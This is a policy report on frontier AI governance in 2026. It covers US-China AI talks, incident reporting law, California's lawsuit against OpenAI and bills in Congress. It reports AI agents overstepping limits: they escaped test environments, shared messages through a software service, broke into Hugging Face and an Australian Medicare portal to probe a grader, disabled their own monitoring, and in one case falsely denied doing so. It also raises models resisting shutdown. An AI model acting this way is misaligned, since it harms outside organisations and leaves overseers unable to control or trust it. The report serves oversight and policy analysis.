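G7 digital ministers discussed frontier AI again at an online meeting on October 20. The chair's statement on AI security raised a high-level group of experts as one option, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. Such a group could advise the ministers quickly when a new danger appeared, but it would not carry out inspections.

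### Talks between the United States and China

An agreement that limited frontier training would achieve little without both the United States and China. Their governments held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump visited China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold a new dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

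On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). This probably made agreement easier, but it also excluded the strongest tool either country uses to slow the other's frontier development. The two countries held the first session of their new AI dialogue as part of their regular trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

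Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed on a continuing dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents. The American and Chinese statements on both points are nearly identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

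An incident channel could be valuable even without any limits on development. If an American company's AI agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the US government. A quick message from Washington could persuade them otherwise. But the message would have to be believable, and federal officials might know about the incident only if the company told them.

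In mid-November, the governments had still not said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought cooperation might start with nonsensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder it.

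Bessent said before the next summit that the dialogue would also involve sharing testing methods (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He expected it to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems too, though China's public summary didn't mention them. Sharing methods is much less intrusive than sharing results, because an American evaluator could explain how to test a model for hacking ability without learning anything about the models Chinese companies are training.

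When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but the scope was unclear because he referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither version would limit which models a country could train.

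Bessent also said that American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that holds this view has little reason to accept a cap on its own developers, especially if it can't check whether China is respecting the same cap. China would be agreeing to a limit while behind in computing power, and might suspect that the limit was meant to keep it behind. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

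## How the rules worked when AI agents caused incidents

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it run programs and use websites. California and the EU already had rules on reporting serious AI incidents, but these did little in the two best-documented cases. Hugging Face's own security team discovered the break-in at the company. OpenAI told an Australian government agency about another break-in 12 weeks after it happened.

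### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI left off the safeguards that customers' versions have, to see the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never planned to release, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

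Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared service for installing software, and they used flaws in that service to reach the internet.

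METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account of the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but most took part anyway, though a few refused.

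The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden data, but they had read about the test online and expected an automated grader to check how they got it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how the agents got the data, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI says that a security alert on July 19 led its staff to the agents, and that the staff connected them to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

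OpenAI could have acted sooner. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On July 5 the security team opened an incident because the agents' activity had knocked out the shared service, but the people leading the response didn't know about the messages. They rebuilt the service, the tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

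OpenAI also had a system that monitors models' reasoning, but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### The Medicare portal

On June 18, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, about the access on September 10, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The model had been working on a health research task (Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026)). It opened public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached any individual patient's records.

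Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations in late September and complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*), but emails and text messages in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that some of the delay was on the government's side. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that three other government systems may also have been affected.

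It isn't clear when OpenAI discovered the breach. It may have been only when the company searched old records after the Hugging Face attack. On July 28 OpenAI (2026) said it was finding a few cases in which models had used exposed passwords or similar credentials on other services, and that it would notify the owners directly. Services Australia got its notice six weeks later.

### Other incidents and how they became public

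Anthropic had disclosed a milder case in April. A researcher challenged an early version of Claude Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. KQED reports that the model did so and then, without being asked, found a way onto the wider internet. On July 20 OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

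| Incident | Who noticed first | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Mythos goes beyond an escape test | The researcher running the test | Anthropic disclosed it |
| An OpenAI model leaves its test environment and posts on GitHub | Apparently OpenAI | OpenAI disclosed it in July |
| An OpenAI model enters the Medicare portal, June 18 | Apparently OpenAI | Australia's prime minister announced it in September |
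| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July 10–13 | Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the attack, then OpenAI admitted its role |
| OpenAI agents gain control of part of OpenAI's own research systems, July 13–19 | OpenAI | OpenAI described it in August |

None of these cases seems to have become public through a report required by AI law. Outsiders therefore know most about the companies that chose to publish. When KQED looked into this in July, only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had disclosed such escapes. Other developers may have had fewer escapes or said less about them.

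OpenAI published more cases of its agents misbehaving as it reviewed its records, reaching a total of 19 by October 16, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). These are separate from the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI found in its own tests. OpenAI also reported in October that two agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

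In its November lawsuit, California said OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state and the company were counting the same kind of event, OpenAI had published fewer than a quarter of the cases by mid-October. But they may have used different definitions, and nobody outside the company can compare the two lists.

### Which legal duties applied

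California's SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack, mainly because nobody was hurt and no catastrophe followed. The Medicare breach falls outside the law for the same reason. Even if the law had required a report, it would have gone confidentially to a state office, not to Services Australia.

It is less clear whether EU rules required OpenAI to report. The code of practice gives OpenAI five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the company can argue that the Act doesn't cover a research model it never put on the market. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun to offer to customers and whose agents copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed a formal report. The AI Office did not send formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic until October.

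Older data breach laws require the hacked organisation to report the breach. California, for example, requires companies to disclose certain breaches of their own systems. These laws work badly if the victim hasn't noticed the breach, as may have been the case in Australia.

Criminal law is also a poor fit, because the main offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act require someone to have broken in knowingly or intentionally, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to attack Hugging Face. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the attack, it would probably count as a crime under the Act and lead to an indictment or sanctions.

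All of these laws leave the testing of unreleased models largely to the developer, and the protections were weakest during that testing. OpenAI later reran the test with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. These could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold, so OpenAI already had much better protection available for its customers than it was using in its own laboratory.

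### An investigation on the company's terms

No law gave outside investigators the right to examine what had happened, so METR needed OpenAI's permission. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, but it analysed the transcripts using roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

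OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR stated that, except where the report noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing else that was important to its conclusions. However, the agreement excluded several questions that a regulator would want to ask:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the agents had got into other systems
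- whether OpenAI had investigated properly and planned adequate repairs
- how the behaviour had arisen in training

METR also disclosed that its staff had kept in mind, when drafting, that a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It stood by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of access would not have to consider that risk.

METR has called for deeper investigations into the causes of such incidents and thinks these investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. The reader thought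 the law should require this access for incidents above a certain severity if companies would not agree to it voluntarily.

### What OpenAI changed

Besides pausing some of its training, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model. It extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also building better-isolated test environments and training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible. New rules are meant to clarify who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run.

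These changes address the failures that OpenAI found, and OpenAI says it has lost a lot of research time to them. But no regulator ordered the changes or has confirmed that they work. In the October cases, agents weakened the monitoring, which is the safeguard OpenAI now relies on most.

A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and California went further than that demand.

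### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed California's suit in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The suit relies on two laws and names both OpenAI and the nonprofit foundation that controls it as defendants. The BBC described it as apparently the first suit by an American state over the Hugging Face attack (Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026)).

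The first is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta applies it to what he calls OpenAI's misleading assurances about secure testing and monitoring. The state doesn't have to prove that any customer lost money. For the fraud part of the claim, it only has to show that the statements were likely to mislead people.

The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of a whole community, such as polluting a river. The California Attorney General argues that unsafe tests threaten any computer connected to the internet and make everyone else pay for protection. This claim seems harder to win because the known intrusions affected a limited number of organisations, but more than 80 losses of control would help the state show that the danger was continuing.

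Bonta wants civil penalties, court-ordered changes and the surrender of profits. OpenAI objected that the suit singles it out, pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards, and said it would continue to work with the attorney general's office, Boone reports.

The complaint alleges OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If those included its published safety framework, the state could in principle also have sued under SB 53. But SB 53 allows only a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, while the older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

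### What courts can do that disclosure laws cannot

According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. In a lawsuit, the state can ask a judge to order the company to hand over more documents, and it can question employees under oath.

This could settle some disputed facts. OpenAI says its own alert on July 19 led it to the agents. The complaint says OpenAI has claimed it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Internal messages from that weekend would probably show which account is right, though a judge might keep some of them confidential.

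An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate its test environments or monitor every test, and could punish the company for disobeying. Neither SB 53 nor any federal law on frontier models places this kind of outside limit on what a developer does with unreleased models. A settlement could contain the same terms and would probably come sooner.

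Courts can also award damages to compensate people for their losses. Damages are not among the main demands in California's complaint, but Hugging Face could sue for the cost of its response. It doesn't appear to have done so. Instead, it has worked with OpenAI on the investigation and joined a programme that gives it access to OpenAI's models for defence.

California's suit is unusual because it concerns how a developer tests models inside the company. Most earlier suits against AI companies concern products that people were already using. Kentucky sued the maker of Character.AI over harm to children, which Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the first state action against an AI chatbot. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, and Sam Altman personally, over ChatGPT, seeking damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC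 Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)).

### The limits of suing afterwards

Lawsuits are slow. In 2000, local governments in California sued paint makers for creating a public nuisance with lead paint, and the companies agreed to pay $305 million in 2019. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction much faster, but the state would have to show that it was likely to win and that waiting would do more harm. By the time of a full trial, OpenAI will probably have replaced its test systems and every model involved.

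The size of the penalties is uncertain too. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, which is negligible for OpenAI. But judges can count misleading statements instead. In 2022, in a case that began in 2016, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

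Anyone who claims damages must also prove that the company caused the harm. This would be fairly easy for Hugging Face, since OpenAI has admitted that its agents carried out the attack and has records of what they did. It is much harder in a case like that of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. His parents allege that ChatGPT caused his death and are suing for negligence, defective design and wrongful death, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*. If someone used a model to help make a biological weapon, investigators might never find out which model was used or how much it had helped.

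Money also can't undo the worst outcomes. A company could owe more than it owns after a catastrophe, so the threat of damages may not make it careful enough. Liability works best for harms that, like the incidents of 2026, are serious but small enough for the company to pay for.

The California case may also make companies less open. Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report on agents that disabled monitoring and its later research on how hard capable models are to supervise, so another developer might decide it is safer to publish nothing. But Hugging Face would have found the break-in whatever OpenAI published, and OpenAI now faces accusations of hiding incidents as well as causing them. A legal duty to report such incidents would reduce the advantage of staying silent, if officials could check whether companies complied.

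## Proposals rejected or still pending

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, an earlier bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have given the state a stronger law to use against OpenAI, but Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. Congress has since considered some of the same ideas, including a power to halt a model, but hasn't passed any of them.

### What Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection for the weights and a way to shut down every copy it controlled. The bill would have barred release of the model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

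Developers would have had to report a safety incident within 72 hours, including a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack, which SB 53 did not cover, might have qualified.

The attorney general could have sued. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, the maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. Even for the cheapest covered model, 10% would have been $10 million, ten times the maximum in SB 53.

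Newsom argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied whether or not anyone used a model in a high-risk setting. The first objection is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later with the same compute threshold. The two bills differ much more in their requirements. SB 53 kept the published safety document, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but dropped the shutdown capability, the audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic had said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

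Independent testing and emergency shutdown have since come back with Newsom's support, in his administration's November 2026 recommendations.

### Stalled plans in Brussels and London

The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in September 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Courts could also have presumed that a company's breach of a duty of care caused the system's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

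Part of the idea survives in the EU's revised product liability directive, which covers software and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they weren't careless, and lets courts order disclosure and presume causation in difficult cases. But only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to sue under another law.

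In Britain, the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its legislative plans, the Labour government said only that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. Ministers then delayed the bill several times, partly to stay close to US policy. The government doesn't appear to have introduced it by early December 2026, and the AI Security Institute still tests models by agreement with their developers.

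### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill in Congress began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released on June 4, 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. Its duties for frontier developers closely followed those in the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Institute for Law & AI notes that CAISI would have overseen independent organisations that audited developers.

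Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake". After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors narrowed the proposal mainly to its frontier provisions, according to Capitol Releases. They introduced the result on July 23 as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies that train models above 10²⁶ operations into three groups, measuring revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

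- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending must also register, publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit of whether it did.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

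Fifty million dollars over three years is about $17 million a year, compared with $500 million a year in SB 53, so a well-funded start-up with modest sales would have to publish a framework. The incident rules are also broader, because a developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to tell the federal government about the Hugging Face attack within three days of learning about it.

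Under the bill, a new under secretary at the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks. Neither California nor New York sets such requirements. The under secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, and the bill has no equivalent of the EU's power to designate capable models that fall below the threshold.

The licensed auditors would have access to unredacted records and would report at least every six months. They would judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. If not, they would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to describe its response. The bill would penalise a developer that doesn't respond, but the relevant section doesn't require the developer to accept the recommendations. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that developers would still decide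 first whether to release a risky model.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, calls it a visibility bill with "a big stick attached".

A first order could last 45 days, and the secretary could issue it without warning in an emergency. The company could get a hearing inside the department, but no court could review the order until the secretary made it final, unless the company raised a constitutional claim. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

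These limits would protect companies less than they seem to. Commerce kept Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 19 days in June, so a similar mistake under this bill could end before any court reviewed it. But the secretary would have to give reasons and notify Congress within three days, and publish any final order. The bill would also bar officials from using any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which might rule out another private export letter like the one Anthropic received, unless officials gave a different reason.

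The bill would bar states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets. Unlike the June draft, the bill sets no end date for this preemption. State attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue over violations. General laws would remain in force, so California's unfair-competition suit against OpenAI could probably continue.

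Trahan published a summary of an updated version on November 19 and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The details above come from the July text.

### The competing bills

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9917, sponsored mainly by California Democrat Ted Lieu, also dates from July 23. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to cut off users and shut a system down. After certain incidents, the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so, then inspect them to verify that they had. Disobeying could cost $20 million a day.

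Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* linked the bill to the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier, but the bill's text is dated July 13. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers the attack, though the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents in the attack had left theirs. Semafor also notes that a capable model might resist being switched off, for example by copying itself elsewhere. A company therefore needs to test its shutdown system against a model that resists.

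Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a third bill, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19. The bill would require safety frameworks, impose civil penalties and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

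In October, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, set out six principles for regulating frontier AI. They include mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, 2026), with a testing role for the federal government (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Other Senate negotiators had been working on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

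| Proposal | Who audits | Who may order a correction or a halt | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Independent organisations under CAISI | Penalties for violations; no clear power to halt a model | Three-year block on laws about model development |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Private auditors, with a licence for the largest developers | Auditors recommend corrections; Commerce can order a halt | Permanent block on state frontier disclosure, audit and incident rules |
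| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security checks compliance with its orders | Homeland Security, after an incident | Overrides only public-records laws |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Outside reviewers | Government, in an emergency | States may go further |
| Cantwell's principles | Independent testers, with a federal role | No bill text yet | No bill text yet |
| Senate draft (September) | Unclear | Government could block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |

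### Private or government auditors?

The FRONTIER Act relies on a private auditing industry that barely exists. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* therefore argues that the government should audit developers itself at first and hand the work over gradually if good private auditors emerge. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a developer's proposal for private assessors, similarly argues that a government team could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies to examine.

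Private auditors also depend on fees from the companies they examine. The FRONTIER Act addresses this with conflict-of-interest rules and lets Commerce revoke a licence if an auditor's methods fail. But it also protects licensed auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe they missed, except those for wilful misconduct. That may attract more auditors but give them less reason to be careful. Government auditors would avoid the fee problem, but CAISI would need a much larger budget.

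### A new Congress in January

None of these bills seems to have passed either chamber. Any still pending when the current session ends will lapse, and although sponsors can reintroduce them, committees will have to start over. When Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, Cantwell is in line to lead the Commerce Committee, which would make mandatory standards more likely to get a hearing.

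A federal law still needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The hardest dispute is probably over whether it should override state law. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute on Cantwell's principles, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law can help consumers and industry only if it replaces the state rules. Many Democrats want states to keep the power to set stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption is a plausible compromise, and it won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft.

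### Licensing

All of the halt powers above apply to models that already exist or are under development, and most require officials to find a danger. A licensing law would require companies to show that a model is safe enough before training or releasing it, much as drug companies must before selling a medicine.

Critics of licensing object that nobody knows what developers should have to prove about a frontier model, and that a slow approval process would favour companies with the largest legal teams. Supporters can answer the second objection by proposing a high threshold that exempts small developers. The first is harder to answer, but it isn't unique to licensing, since auditors under the FRONTIER Act would also have to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risks.

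The US Constitution may limit licensing too, because courts are very suspicious of laws that require permission to publish. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that export licensing of encryption source code violated the First Amendment, though it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In 2001 another appeals court upheld a ban on posting code that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the government could regulate what the code did. A licensing requirement for publishing model weights would therefore be open to challenge, while one for training runs looks more like ordinary regulation of conduct.

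No government seems to legally require a safety licence to train a frontier model. China's approval system for public chatbots comes closest. The American reviews of June and July 2026 were not conducted under a licensing statute.

### Limits on training compute

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, proposed a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a twelfth of what training the 200-billion-parameter example would take. A compute cap like this would avoid arguments over whether a model is dangerous, and it would apply before the model was finished.

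The cap's main weakness is that training keeps getting more efficient. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a model equal to that example would fit under the cap in about two years and three months. If it improves 60-fold a year, that would take about seven months. Officials could keep lowering the cap, but it would then begin to affect universities and small companies.

Restricting the research that produces these gains would be even harder. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* found that about half of the innovations it catalogued would have been possible even for researchers limited to eight H100 chips. The institute's treaty would restrict some research for this reason, but those restrictions would raise the constitutional problem again in the United States and be very hard to police. A cap could still delay frontier development, especially if it also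 slowed the building of large clusters. No government seems to have capped its own developers' training compute.

### A pause on superintelligence

In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute called on developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies did. The institute's statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were among the first to sign it.

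Supporters of a pause argue that a mistake with AI far more capable than people might be impossible to correct, so testing after the fact would be too late. OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits based on a similar worry, but companies would set those limits themselves. A legal ban needs a definition that inspectors can apply during training. Neither compute nor perplexity reliably shows when a model is about to become superintelligent, so a workable ban would have to take effect well before that point and would block many useful models.

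Opponents also argue that a pause would let China take the lead. Chinese models are about seven months behind on average, so an American pause longer than that could let them catch up. Supporters reply that Chinese developers would slow down too, since they rely partly on American research and models. That is probably true to some extent, but Chinese companies would still have their own researchers and chips.

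Most supporters of a pause therefore want an international agreement, with inspections of large data centres. No government has adopted a pause, and neither the US nor China has publicly offered one. Cantwell and 16 other senators have asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on guardrails and global standards for frontier models (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). Their request covers how companies develop, test and use the models but doesn't ask either country to stop building them.
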